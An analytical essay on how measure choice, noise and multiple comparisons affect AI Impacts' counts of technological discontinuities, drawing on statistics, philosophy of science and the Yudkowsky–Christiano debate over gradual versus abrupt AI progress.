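Thirty-eight independent series like the one in the example, each a century long and with a known past rate, would contain an average of 1.6 false ten-year jumps in total with noise of 0.15, and 24 with noise of 0.20. AI Impacts' study found 88 jumps of at least ten years. This comparison is rough, because the study's trends differ too much in length and speed for a proper test, but noise could plausibly account for a fair share of those jumps.

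Noise in the yearly steps cannot realistically produce the 39 jumps of at least a hundred years. At 5 percent growth, a jump of that size in one year means a 156-fold gain, which would take 25 standard deviations of noise even in the noisier case. A past rate that looks close to zero can produce jumps this large, and so can missing data. Most of the 39 failed AI Impacts' robustness check.

### If progress has heavy tails

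The normal distribution makes extreme steps very rare. A heavy-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation has more of them, offset by more years of little change. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example, raises the chance of a ten-year jump in a century from 4 to 40 percent on one measure, and from 29 to 98 percent across eight, when its standard deviation is set to 0.15.

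The change is more striking at 0.06, the typical noise for a technology that improves by 5 percent a year. Normally distributed noise gives practically no false jumps at that level, while heavy-tailed noise gives a 3.5 percent chance of a false jump on one measure and a 25 percent chance of at least one across eight.

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors. However, in their simulations heavy tails mostly affected forecasts over short periods, and a search for jumps uses the shortest period, a single step. Their actual errors at one and two years were a little larger than the model predicted, though within the range expected from chance. The study therefore gives more support for using the normal distribution to forecast costs a decade ahead than to judge how often costs fall abruptly in a year.

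Heavy tails also make it harder to define a false jump. If a technology regularly improves in large steps, finding one on some measure is unsurprising, but the progress is still abrupt. Someone estimating how often progress is abrupt would count these steps. A large step would mislead only someone who concluded from it that the technology of that particular year was exceptional.

### Measures that move together

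The eight measures in the example are independent, but real measures of one technology are usually correlated. A gin that cleans more cotton per worker will probably also clean more cotton per day. If all eight measures always moved together, plotting them would be the same as running one test, and the chance of a false jump would stay at 4 percent.

Geneticists have the same problem when they test neighbouring variants in DNA, which people tend to inherit together. In 2004, the geneticist Dale Nyholt proposed a formula for the effective number of tests, meaning the number of independent tests that would carry about the same risk. It uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, a set of numbers that are all equal to one when the measures are unrelated and become more unequal as they overlap:

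Effective number = 1 + (k − 1) × (1 − variance of the eigenvalues ÷ k)

For eight measures, each correlated at 0.7 with every other, one eigenvalue is 5.9 and the other seven are 0.3. Their variance is 3.92, which gives:

1 + 7 × (1 − 3.92 ÷ 8) ≈ 4.6

The eight measures count as 4.6 independent ones. With normal noise of 0.15, this lowers the chance of at least one false jump in a century from 29 percent, the figure for eight independent measures, to 18 percent.

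This is an approximation that can be poor for extreme steps. Correlation describes how measures move together across all years, but a search for jumps uses only the most unusual years. If one measure shows a false jump in some year, another measure correlated with it at 0.7 has only about a 13 percent chance of jumping in the same year. Most false jumps therefore occur on one measure at a time, and extra measures add more risk than the formula implies. A direct calculation for normal noise gives an effective number of 5.8 and a 22 percent chance. With noise of 0.20, where a jump is less extreme, the direct calculation gives 4.6, the same as Nyholt's formula.

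With heavy tails, the error can go the other way. If the largest steps come from events that affect every measure at once, the measures jump together more often than their usual correlation implies, and the effective number is lower. The Pyramid of Djoser's three jumps in structure height are an example.

### How flexible choices combine

Researchers can vary more than the measure. To show how misleading flexible analysis can be, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. Their analysis found a statistically significant effect (p = 0.040): the Beatles song had made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth.

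The researchers then used simulations to measure the effect of four common choices. They generated data for groups of 20 people from a single normal distribution, so no treatment had any effect, and repeated this 15,000 times. A simulated researcher tried each permitted analysis and counted a success if any of them was significant at the 5 percent level.

| What the researcher could vary | False-positive rate |
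|---|---|
| Outcome: either of two measures correlated at 0.50, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: test at 20 people per group, then add 10 more if there is no result | 7.7% |
| Controls: leave out gender, control for it, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions: run three, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and controls | 30.9% |
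| All four | 60.7% |

The choice of outcome involves three tests, one on each of two measures and one on their average. If the tests were independent, the formula would give a false-positive rate of 14.3 percent. The simulated rate is lower, at 9.5 percent, because the two measures overlap and their average depends on both. About 1.9 independent tests would give the same rate.

The combined rate of 60.7 percent is much higher than the roughly 35 percent expected if the four choices each added their own independent risk. The risk grows faster because a researcher can combine every option for one choice with every option for the others. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three sets of controls and four ways of comparing the conditions allow as many as 72 analyses. Many of these overlap, so together they carry about the same risk as 18 independent tests.

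Even with a stricter significance threshold of 1 percent, a researcher with all four choices open gets a false positive 21.5 percent of the time.

These percentages do not apply directly to technological jumps, since AI Impacts' thresholds are not significance levels. The simulated researcher also tries every analysis, while a real one may stop after two or three. On the other hand, Simmons and colleagues note that they left out many common choices, such as having more than two outcome measures. Choices multiply in the same way in a search for jumps, because someone who can vary the measure, the shape of the trend and the time window can try all the combinations, and a false jump may appear in only one of them.

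### Searching for the date of a break

A search for jumps usually covers many dates as well as many measures. AI Impacts checks each suitable data point in a series, which is why the example counts a century of chances. Economists have studied this problem closely because they often want to know whether and when an economy's trend changed.

*The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) examined whether economic series follow a random walk, in which shocks last, or vary around a trend to which they return. Perron's method allowed for one change in the level or slope of the trend, and he took its date as known, either the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock. But economists single out those years partly because they have seen how the data changed afterwards.

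Christiano measured how much this matters in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, a 1988 working paper published in a journal in 1992. He created 1,000 artificial histories of the American economy, none containing a break, by shuffling the irregularities in actual quarterly data from 1948 to 1987. For each history, he calculated an F statistic at 154 possible break dates. The more the fit improves when the trend is allowed to change at a date, the larger the statistic.

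According to a standard table, F should exceed 3.1 only 5 percent of the time. When Christiano chose the date with the largest F, it exceeded 3.1 in at least 98 percent of the histories. This was partly because the standard table was wrong for data of this kind, even with the date fixed in advance. He therefore calculated correct values for each date, about 5.5 for one in the middle of the period, and searched again. The ranges below come from two models of an economy with no break.

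| Dates searched | Histories with a false break |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 5% |
| 1973 to 1978 | 17% to 20% |
| 1970 to 1979 | 24% to 28% |
| 1949 to 1987 | 65% to 72% |

Testing all 154 dates carries about the same risk of finding a jump by chance as running 20 to 25 independent tests, because neighbouring dates divide the data in almost the same way.

In the real data, the largest F was 6.14, for the first quarter of 1950. If an economist had picked that date without looking at the data, an F this high would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of occurring without a break. Taking the search across dates into account raised the chance to over 40 percent. The largest F would have had to reach 10.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Christiano warned that such a strict standard might miss real breaks, but he found no good evidence of a break with less strict versions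 either.

Even with the same data and the same oil-shock date, the p-value for a break depends on which dates were searched. F was 3.17 for the second quarter of 1973, which is just significant by the standard table, with a p-value of 4.5 percent. If an economist had searched only the years 1973 to 1978, the correct p-value would be 40 to 60 percent. If they had searched the whole decade, it would be 60 to 75 percent.

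Allowing for a search can strengthen a finding as well as weaken it. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash*, Zivot and Andrews (1992) reanalysed Perron's data but estimated the break dates instead of fixing them. They found weaker evidence against random walks than Perron had for many of the series, but stronger evidence for several others, including industrial production and real GNP. FORRT's catalogue of replications therefore lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. Evidence can become stronger if another date fits the data so much better than Perron's that it outweighs the stricter standard that a search requires.

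Economists no longer need to run new simulations for every search, because they can use a published table. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the version he first published in 1993. For a change in one parameter, such as the slope of a trend, a result must exceed 3.79 to meet the 5 percent standard if the economist tests only the midpoint of the series. It must exceed 8.68 if they search the middle 70 percent. At a single date fixed in advance, a result of at least 8.68 would have only a 0.3 percent chance of occurring without a break, so the search raises the chance of a false finding about as much as running 16 independent tests. The same values apply to similar searches, such as those for the date when progress in AI sped up. However, they assume a long series, and many histories of technology are short.

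### What the standard corrections need

For separate tests, the simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. A researcher who will accept a 5 percent chance of any false finding across eight tests uses a significance threshold of 0.625 percent (5 ÷ 8) for each one. The correction still works if the tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. Replacing eight with an effective number of tests, such as 4.6, makes it less strict, but corrects too little if that number is too low.

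In the example with normal noise, eight measures over a century make 800 tests. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, the threshold must rise from 10 years to 11.5 with noise of 0.15, and to 15.3 with noise of 0.20. These changes are small because the chance of an extreme step falls very fast in a normal distribution. With heavy-tailed noise of 0.15, the threshold would have to be about 45 years. AI Impacts' 100-year threshold keeps the total risk below 5 percent in all three cases, if the researcher knows the past rate of progress.

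A researcher who expects to find many jumps may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a standard method for this in 1995. The researcher sorts the p values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which rises with rank. For eight tests and a rate of 5 percent, the limits are 0.625 percent for the smallest p value, 1.25 percent for the next, and so on up to 5 percent for the largest. The researcher finds the largest p value that meets its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p value. This method suits a survey of technological history better than Bonferroni does, because one false jump among twenty would hardly change the picture.

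Both corrections need a p value for each test and a complete list of the tests, and AI Impacts' study has neither. The researchers did not model the noise in their trends, so a jump of 12 years has no p value. They published the trends they completed, but they also abandoned some measures partway and ruled out others at the start. Someone could add a noise model to the published data, at least for the longer series, but reconstructing the list of tests would be much harder.

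Christiano noticed that even an honest account of one's own search may be incomplete. An economist may test only a few dates around 1973 because a colleague who had already looked at the whole decade recommended them. The correction should then cover the colleague's search, which the economist may know nothing about. An inventor's claim or a striking graph can lead a historian of technology to a measure in the same way. If the historian got the idea for the measure from the data, there may never have been a list of measures to correct for.

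## Does it matter that the measure was chosen after the breakthrough?

Someone suggested to AI Impacts that breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear of the barrel, were a technological jump. The researchers thought these rifles might have excelled in firing rate, so they tested that. Grace reports that other guns of the period fired about as fast, and the team found no jump. If they had found one, it would have come from a single test, with no others to correct for. But they would still have chosen the measure because of the rifle, just as they would have chosen range for a rifle known for its range.

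### How a single test can carry the risk of many

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes four ways of testing data. In its notation, y is the data, T is the test, and φ stands for the choices behind the test, such as which measure to use and which cases to leave out.

| Procedure | Notation | What a historian of technology would do |
|---|---|---|
| Only one possible test | T(y) | Use the only measure there is |
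| A test chosen in advance | T(y; φ) | Pick one of several measures before seeing any data |
| One test that depends on the data | T(y; φ(y)) | Learn what the machine did well, then test only that |
| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | Test every measure and report the largest jump |

Gelman and Loken doubt that researchers often fish for results, but think they often run a single test chosen in light of the data. When critics raise multiple comparisons, these researchers feel accused of fishing and reply that they ran only one analysis. Even if they did, this doesn't answer the criticism, because a p value also depends on what they would have done with different data. It is the chance of getting a result at least this strong when there is no effect, counted over all the data that might have turned up.

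In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices* (2018), Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics, asked Gelman whether this was just multiple testing. The researcher runs fewer tests than in multiple testing, but the risk of a false finding can be the same. With eight independent measures and noise of 0.15, the chance of a false jump in a century was 4 percent on one measure and 29 percent on at least one of the eight. A historian who looks at all eight graphs and tests only the one with the steepest step runs a single test but still faces the 29 percent risk. If the machine's reputation leads the historian to that graph half of the time and to a random one otherwise, the risk is about 17 percent.

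Stating a theory in advance is not enough to prevent this. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported in 2011 that students could sense where a computer was about to show an erotic image. He and his colleagues later told critics that they had predicted the effect for erotic images. Gelman and Loken accept that they had, but point out that a score significantly below chance would also have fitted the theory, since arousal might interfere with the students' powers. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A historian can likewise be sure that the steam engine was revolutionary before deciding which measure to use as evidence.

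Another of their examples is directly about the choice of measure. A study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth used a set of questions from Denmark. In the American sample, the effect the researchers were looking for was not significant on the full set, but it became significant when they dropped two questions that seemed unreliable in the United States. The researchers decided to drop them after seeing the American answers, though they may have had good reasons.

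AI Impacts' search for a jump caused by penicillin followed a similar path. Grace explains that the team expected penicillin to have caused a jump in something, and looked at syphilis because it was an important use of the drug. Syphilis deaths and cases in the United States showed no jump of more than ten years. The researchers then looked at effectiveness, and found that penicillin worked only slightly better than its predecessor, provided that patients took it, but was far less unpleasant to take. They therefore considered the overall burden of treatment, including the suffering it caused. They had no figures for this, but a rough look at the history showed no clear jump, because treatment had already been improving so fast that doctors were still using mercury shortly before penicillin's predecessor appeared.

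Grace reports all these attempts. If the last measure had shown a jump and she had reported only that one, it would have seemed an obvious choice, with a good medical reason behind it. In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this kind of practice "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. Survey data in the paper suggest that some forms of it are common and widely disapproved of.

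HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) involves concealment, but AI Impacts says openly that its researchers chose measures near suspected jumps. Readers can therefore allow for the bias, though disclosing it doesn't change the chance of finding a false jump.

### Selection also exaggerates the size of a jump

Suppose that a new machine is truly 20 years ahead of its trend on all eight measures, but that poor records make each estimate uncertain by a factor of ten. That is, one standard deviation of error multiplies or divides the number of years by ten, so about two thirds of the estimates lie between 2 and 200 years. If the errors are normal on this logarithmic scale and independent, the largest of the eight lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the truth:

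Overstatement = 10^1.42 ≈ 26

The historian who reports the largest estimate would typically report a jump of about 520 years. A jump that belongs near the bottom of the "substantial" category would then be classified as "large".

| Number of measures | Error of a factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times too large | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 26 |
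| 20 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 74 |

Errors that the measures share reduce the effect, because they raise or lower all the estimates together. If the errors of the eight measures have a correlation of 0.7, the largest estimate is about 6 times too large instead of 26 times.

A threshold can exaggerate jumps even when the historian chooses one measure in advance. With a true jump of 20 years and the same factor of ten, the estimate exceeds 100 years about 24 percent of the time. If historians publish only those cases, the typical published jump is about 390 years.

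A factor of ten is a lot, but estimates of the size of a real jump can differ by more. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if one expects linear or exponential growth. Grace notes that it was roughly 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the Royal Navy's warships better.

Two measures can differ without either being wrong. The nuclear bomb improved energy per kilogram far more than energy per dollar. The per-kilogram figure is accurate, but it exaggerates the bomb's lead if readers take it as a general measure of progress in explosives. Gelman and Loken cite a related warning by Macartan Humphreys and colleagues that it is a mistake to draw conclusions only from the measure with the significant result, even if the researcher reasons, perhaps correctly, that it is the least noisy one.

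### The case that timing is irrelevant

Many philosophers deny that the date of a hypothesis can affect the evidence for it. For example, "Fat Man" released about 2,400 times as much energy per kilogram as the best explosive of 1942, and that ratio is the same no matter when or why a historian chose to calculate it. If it is good evidence that explosives jumped in 1945, it is good evidence regardless of when someone thought of the measure.

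The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this view to the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it, and that reason adds to the support from the data. If the hypothesis was just a guess, proposing it first adds nothing. On this view, a measure that engineers used before a breakthrough deserves more trust only because they had a reason to use it, and a historian can assess that reason afterwards.

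Colin Howson's example of an urn supports Keynes. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and only then proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. This hypothesis came from the data, and the data still support it very well. So data can support a claim that was built to fit them.

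*The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) extends this defence to concealed hypotheses. In its example, a researcher has students eat an apple a day, measures various outcomes and finds that their mood improves. The researcher then learns from the literature that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it, and writes up the study as if this reasoning had come first. Rubin argues that readers lose nothing, since they can judge the reasoning without the new result and then let the result raise or lower their confidence. By the same argument, a historian could justify choosing firing rate as the measure by citing what armies wanted before breech-loading rifles existed, even if the historian got the idea from those rifles.

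Rubin's argument works for the theory, because the reasoning about vitamin C is just as plausible whenever someone finds it. The result is still a problem, because the researcher measured various outcomes and the improvement in mood may be the most striking of several chance results. If sleep or memory had improved instead, the literature might well have offered a theory for that. A reader who does not know about the other results will give the improvement in mood too much weight.

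### What timing can reveal

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines two people who both predict heads for the last of 100 coin tosses. One has watched the first 99 and recites their results. The other predicted all 100 beforehand and has been right about the first 99. People told Maher they would give the first person's prediction a probability of about one half and the second's a probability near one. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 600 billion billion billion attempts, so the second person almost certainly has some way of predicting the coin.

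Successful prediction is therefore evidence that the method is reliable. Maher finds the same reasoning in chemists' reaction to Dmitri Mendeleyev's 1871 periodic table, which contained 62 elements and described three undiscovered ones. After two of these were found, chemists became much more confident in the third, although the evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64. But in Maher's analysis, someone who already knew how reliable the method was would normally learn nothing more from whether the prediction came before the evidence.

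Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. In that version, the person who watched the tosses seems about as likely to be right about the next one as the person who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, the philosopher John Worrall replies to Maher and Lange and argues that Maher does not show that the order in time matters in any scientifically significant way. If so, Keynes was right about timing itself, but timing can still be a useful clue when people cannot observe how someone arrived at a claim.

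Overfitting is one thing it can be a clue to. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a fault only if the method fails to guard against fitting the noise as well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example, Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If an observer can inspect both theories and score them for fit and simplicity, it makes no difference who predicted what. One such score, due to Hirotugu Akaike, is:

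Score = log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version − number of adjustable parameters

An observer who knows only that Penny's predictions succeeded has reason to trust her theory more, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed.

A measure has adjustable parts too. "The time to send a 140-character message across the Atlantic by the fastest system that has ever worked" specifies a length, a route and a rule for systems that broke down. Someone who chooses these details after learning about the cable can make its jump larger. Unlike the parameters of a curve, these details have no standard penalty, so it is still useful to know when they were chosen.

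According to Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Timing is not part of this definition. Suppose a teacher averages a class's exam scores and then claims that the result is the class average. The data suggested the claim, but a false claim would not have fitted them. Mayo contrasts such cases with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but a search that wide would probably have found some by chance.

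The narrow claim that energy per kilogram jumped in 1945 is like the class average. The graph is strong evidence for it, because it would be very hard to get a 2,400-fold gain from the data if there had been no jump, no matter who chose the measure or when. The broader claim that the bomb was a jump in explosives generally is more like the study of infants if the historian looked for whichever measure showed a jump. In that case, the same graph is weak evidence for it.

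A rough calculation shows how much choosing the measure afterwards weakens a jump as evidence of a breakthrough. Suppose that a broad breakthrough has a 60 percent chance of causing a jump on each of eight independent measures, and an ordinary improvement has a 5 percent chance. A jump on one measure picked at random is 12 times as likely for the breakthrough. If a historian searches all eight measures and reports any jump, they will almost always find one for the breakthrough, but they will also find one for the ordinary improvement 34 percent of the time. The reported jump is therefore only three times as likely for the breakthrough.

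If the historian publishes all eight results, the order in which the measures were chosen no longer matters. One jump and seven misses would be about 36 times as likely for an ordinary improvement as for a breakthrough, so the results together would be strong evidence against a breakthrough, even though the jump alone seemed to favour one. This assumes that breakthroughs improve most measures, and some do not.

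Choosing the measure late can occasionally be an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an argument that scientists are less likely to have manipulated data that existed before the hypothesis. For example, the builders of the *Great Eastern* could not have adjusted its size to suit a trend line drawn 160 years later.

### What AI Impacts wanted to learn

AI Impacts wanted to learn roughly how easy it is to find large discontinuities and in what situations they arise. It did not try to estimate how common discontinuities are in a well-defined class of measures, partly because good data are so scarce. It says its cases are likely to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

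Choosing a measure after the breakthrough does little harm if the purpose is to show that abrupt progress can happen, since that requires only clear examples. Gelman and Loken themselves say that multiple comparisons are not a huge problem where real differences are large and measurement errors are small. The strongest of AI Impacts' ten large robust events fit that description.

But Grace also reports rates. Large robust jumps make up an average of 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend and 14 percent of its total progress. She concludes that jumps are more common than she had thought. An earlier AI Impacts page had called jumps of more than about ten years rare, with around five verified examples. How common jumps appear to be depends on how the researchers chose the trends, so the skew matters a great deal here.

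### Can anyone recognise a natural measure without hindsight?

The earlier page limited its claim to "natural and desirable metrics". This excluded measures built around a jump, such as the seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, and measures on which nobody is trying to do well. For example, the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns could rise sharply if one rich person took an interest, without any change in the technology. It also excluded measures with unnecessary details. AI Impacts expected miles per dollar to jump more for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more for scooters than for all transport.

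Anyone could reject the marshmallow unicorn measure without knowing whether it had ever shown a jump. Other cases are harder, because a breakthrough can make a measure seem more natural than it did before. Kerr had a similar worry about hypotheses. Rubin reports that Kerr thought it might be impossible for people who know a result to work out how plausible a hypothesis would have seemed without it. Rubin answers that hindsight may distort a scientist's private feelings, but other people can check the reasons the scientist gives in public.

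The best public reason for choosing a measure is that people kept records of it before the breakthrough. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, a speed record for Atlantic crossings, long before an aircraft crossed the ocean, so nobody invented passenger speed to make Alcock and Brown's flight look impressive. Superconductors are an even better example. According to Grace, the highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct had been rising gradually since 1911, and physicists understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. When a material passed 90 kelvin in 1987, it broke a record that physicists already cared about and exceeded a limit that many had accepted.

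The altitude record, which made the Paris Gun one of the ten events, is more doubtful. Grace suggests it may have depended more on changing demand for loosely related purposes than on technical progress. The Germans wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and the shells went so high because they had to travel that far. If AI Impacts had strictly applied its rule against measures that nobody is trying to improve, it might have left altitude out.

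Four of the ten events come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. These may break the rule against unnecessary details, because they are narrower than a measure of speed in general. The route did matter to merchants in London and New York, but a researcher who insisted on the broadest measures would have used the general airspeed record, which did not jump in 1919.

Even a natural measure requires some choices. One altitude record belongs to a set of pellets that kept moving away from the Earth after launch, so the size of their jump depends on when their height is measured. The team somewhat arbitrarily used their height after one day. Grace could show that this choice did not affect the finding, since the jump was already robust by then.

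### Counting events instead of jumps

Counting events, as Grace prefers, avoids counting one breakthrough several times. The Pyramid of Djoser was a jump in three height records, but these were identical until much later, so together they contain no more information about the pyramid than one alone.

New measures can still add new events, though. Beauvais Cathedral, St Nikolai in Hamburg and Rouen Cathedral were large jumps only in the record for freestanding structures still standing. By including that record, the researchers added three events to their wider list of 63. They judged none of the three to be robust, so the headline figure of ten did not change. But a researcher with enough measures could keep finding events that did not appear under earlier measures.

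Grace recommends expressing the number of jumps as a fraction of the trends considered. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contain a large robust jump. Treating the three height records that share the Pyramid of Djoser as one trend would make it 10 of 36, or 28 percent. Duplicates of this kind don't change the fraction much, but it still depends on which trends the researchers chose.

### Jumps that nobody was looking for

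Grace used to think that jumps were rare because so many of the suggested cases turned out to show smooth progress. She changed her mind partly because the team later found many discontinuities "where we weren't necessarily looking for them". This is a good answer to the objection that the measures were chosen to fit known breakthroughs. The researchers applied their formula to every suitable point in a series, so they could find a jump at a ship or a cathedral that nobody had suggested.

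In her remark, Grace does not say how many of these unexpected jumps there were, and some of them are weak. Missing data could easily explain the jumps for the two early cotton gins, for example. A search for the printing press's effect on book production found several jumps in nearby centuries. Grace does not find it very surprising for a point to be a hundred years ahead when the series is noisy and has one data point per century. She also says the systematic method finds many jumps that do not look remarkable to the naked eye, and she is unsure how important they are.

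The unexpected jumps also don't come from a random set of trends. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a trend the team chose for one suspected jump is more likely than most to contain other jumps, such as the Meidum Pyramid's soon after Djoser's.

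### When the upper bound would fail

Grace's argument for treating the 32 percent as, at best, an upper bound is reasonable, but it takes account of only one source of error, the team's preference for trends that seemed likely to jump. Leaving chance aside:

Observed share = true share × effect of selection × proportion of jumps detected

If selection doubled the share of trends with a large robust jump and the researchers detected them all, the true share would be 16 percent. If selection raised the share by only a quarter and they detected half of the jumps, the true share would be about 51 percent, well above the supposed bound. The bound holds only if selection raised the share at least as much as missed jumps lowered it.

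The team probably missed some jumps. Some may lie outside the periods they covered, and a real jump in a sparse or erratic series would fail the robustness test. Grace takes the unexpected jumps to mean that the team's efforts to seek out jumps "just weren't very effective". If selection worked poorly, the sample is less biased, but there is also less reason to treat its rate as an upper bound. However, product features were the largest group, with 16 of the 38 trends, and jumped far more often than the rest, which she considers some evidence that the selection worked.

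An arbitrary trend might also be one that AI Impacts would have excluded. Its researchers left out contrived measures because they expected such measures to jump often, so the bound applies at most to natural measures. Anyone who uses it has to decide which measures are natural.

The sample of 38 trends is also small. If the trends had been independent and the researchers had drawn them at random, finding 12 with a large robust jump would be compatible with a true share of roughly 19 to 47 percent. A cautious upper bound would therefore be closer to a half than to a third, unless selection inflated the observed share enough to offset this uncertainty.

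## Can the same freedom make a real jump look smooth?

The freedom to choose a measure can hide jumps as well as produce them, even when every published figure is accurate. A historian who wanted to show that explosives improved gradually could publish the graph of energy per dollar, which shows no clear jump in 1945, and leave out the graph of energy per kilogram, which shows the jump. In debates about AI, critics accuse gradualists, who expect its abilities to grow without large jumps, of choosing measures this way.

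### Smooth lines found in hindsight

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. Paul Christiano (the AI researcher, not the economist who searched for breaks in American GNP) expects each powerful system to follow one that was only slightly weaker. In an earlier essay, he predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one.

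Yudkowsky replied that some step in any process is always "continuous on some level", and that this doesn't prevent abrupt results. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists built in a squash court in Chicago. An almost critical reactor did exist beforehand, about an hour earlier. What changed in that hour was the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation:

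Neutrons after n generations = starting neutrons × (multiplication factor)^n

Going from 0.999 to 1.001 raises a reactor's neutron multiplication factor by only 0.2 percent. But after 10,000 generations, a million starting neutrons would fall to about 45 at 0.999 and grow to about 22 billion at 1.001. A graph of the multiplication factor therefore looks smooth even though the reactor's output changes abruptly.

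In the comments on the exchange, Yudkowsky added that somebody can always draw a straight line in hindsight, "once they know which graph to draw". The commenters then argued about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Matthew Barnett plotted how well successive models predicted text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection, and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern, another commenter, replied that this score had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact, because people were impressed by what the model could do. Gwern doubted that anyone had predicted which abilities would come with which score. Yudkowsky compared the gradualists' argument to a shell game, in which abilities jump and someone points to a different line that stayed smooth, then tells everyone to expect abilities to improve smoothly.

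Barnett found it suspicious that the smooth quantity was easy to measure and the abrupt one was not. He has a point, because nobody can calculate a jump in an undefined ability, and even when the ability is defined, the scoring rule can create or remove a sharp gain. Another commenter suggested revenue, which had stayed at zero for this kind of model until GPT-3. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some, which is also why AI Impacts excludes things counted for the first time. The Penn Treebank score was the measure with the most data, but none of this makes it a good measure of what GPT-3 could do.

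### AlphaGo from inside and outside the laboratory

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A commenter in a later debate was willing to believe that AlphaGo's progress would look continuous on a graph of Elo, a rating based on game results, but only if the graph was limited to DeepMind's London headquarters and to about four of the 54 years people had worked on computer Go. To everyone else, the program seemed to appear suddenly.

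A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose the best public programs had been gaining 50 points a year when a laboratory started work in private, and that the laboratory gained 1,000 points in two years while the public record stood still. When it reveals its program, the public record jumps:

1,000 ÷ 50 − 2 = 18 years

The laboratory's own monthly records show a steady gain of about 42 points a month, with no jump. The private and public graphs end with the same program and differ only in the source of the data, the time window and the interval between data points. The private graph is the better guide to how engineers make progress, and the public one to how much warning everyone else had.

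When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the graph's vertical axis would be, but the horizontal axis matters too. Christiano said he would plot Elo in Go against time or research spending. He thinks AlphaGo pulled ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field in which individual programmers had set the record. If so, performance could have jumped when plotted against time but risen smoothly when plotted against spending.

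Changing the expected curve can also remove most of a jump, as the hyperbolic trend does for the *Great Eastern*. Under AI Impacts' early restriction to natural measures, a gradualist could also exclude a measure as unnatural because it jumped.

The threshold alone may be enough to keep AlphaGo from counting as a substantial discontinuity. Christiano put the jump at a few years. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate, which would make the win over Lee Sedol about eight years early. AI Impacts requires a jump of at least 10 years, so a gradualist could exclude AlphaGo on either figure without any private data.

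### Two claims that a long list makes true

A commenter in another online discussion took the criticism further. The commenter accepted that a gradualist could truthfully say every innovation smoothly continued a past trend on some measure, over some period, but called this claim worthless because practically nothing could contradict it. The claim would hold even if an AI rapidly rewrote itself into a superintelligence, since each version would be only a modest improvement on the last.

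The claim that some measure jumped has the same weakness. Each claim needs only one suitable measure, so adding measures can make it true but never false. The chance of at least one jump among k independent measures was 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of a jump on each. The matching formula for smoothness is:

Chance that some measure was smooth = 1 − p^k

Suppose again that a broad breakthrough has a 60 percent chance of causing a jump on each measure, and an ordinary improvement has a 5 percent chance. The table shows how strongly each claim then supports one explanation over the other.

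| Measures to choose from | "Some measure jumped" favours a breakthrough by | "Some measure was smooth" favours an ordinary improvement by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 8.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 | 3.0 times | 1.02 times |
| 50 | 1.08 times | 1.00 times |

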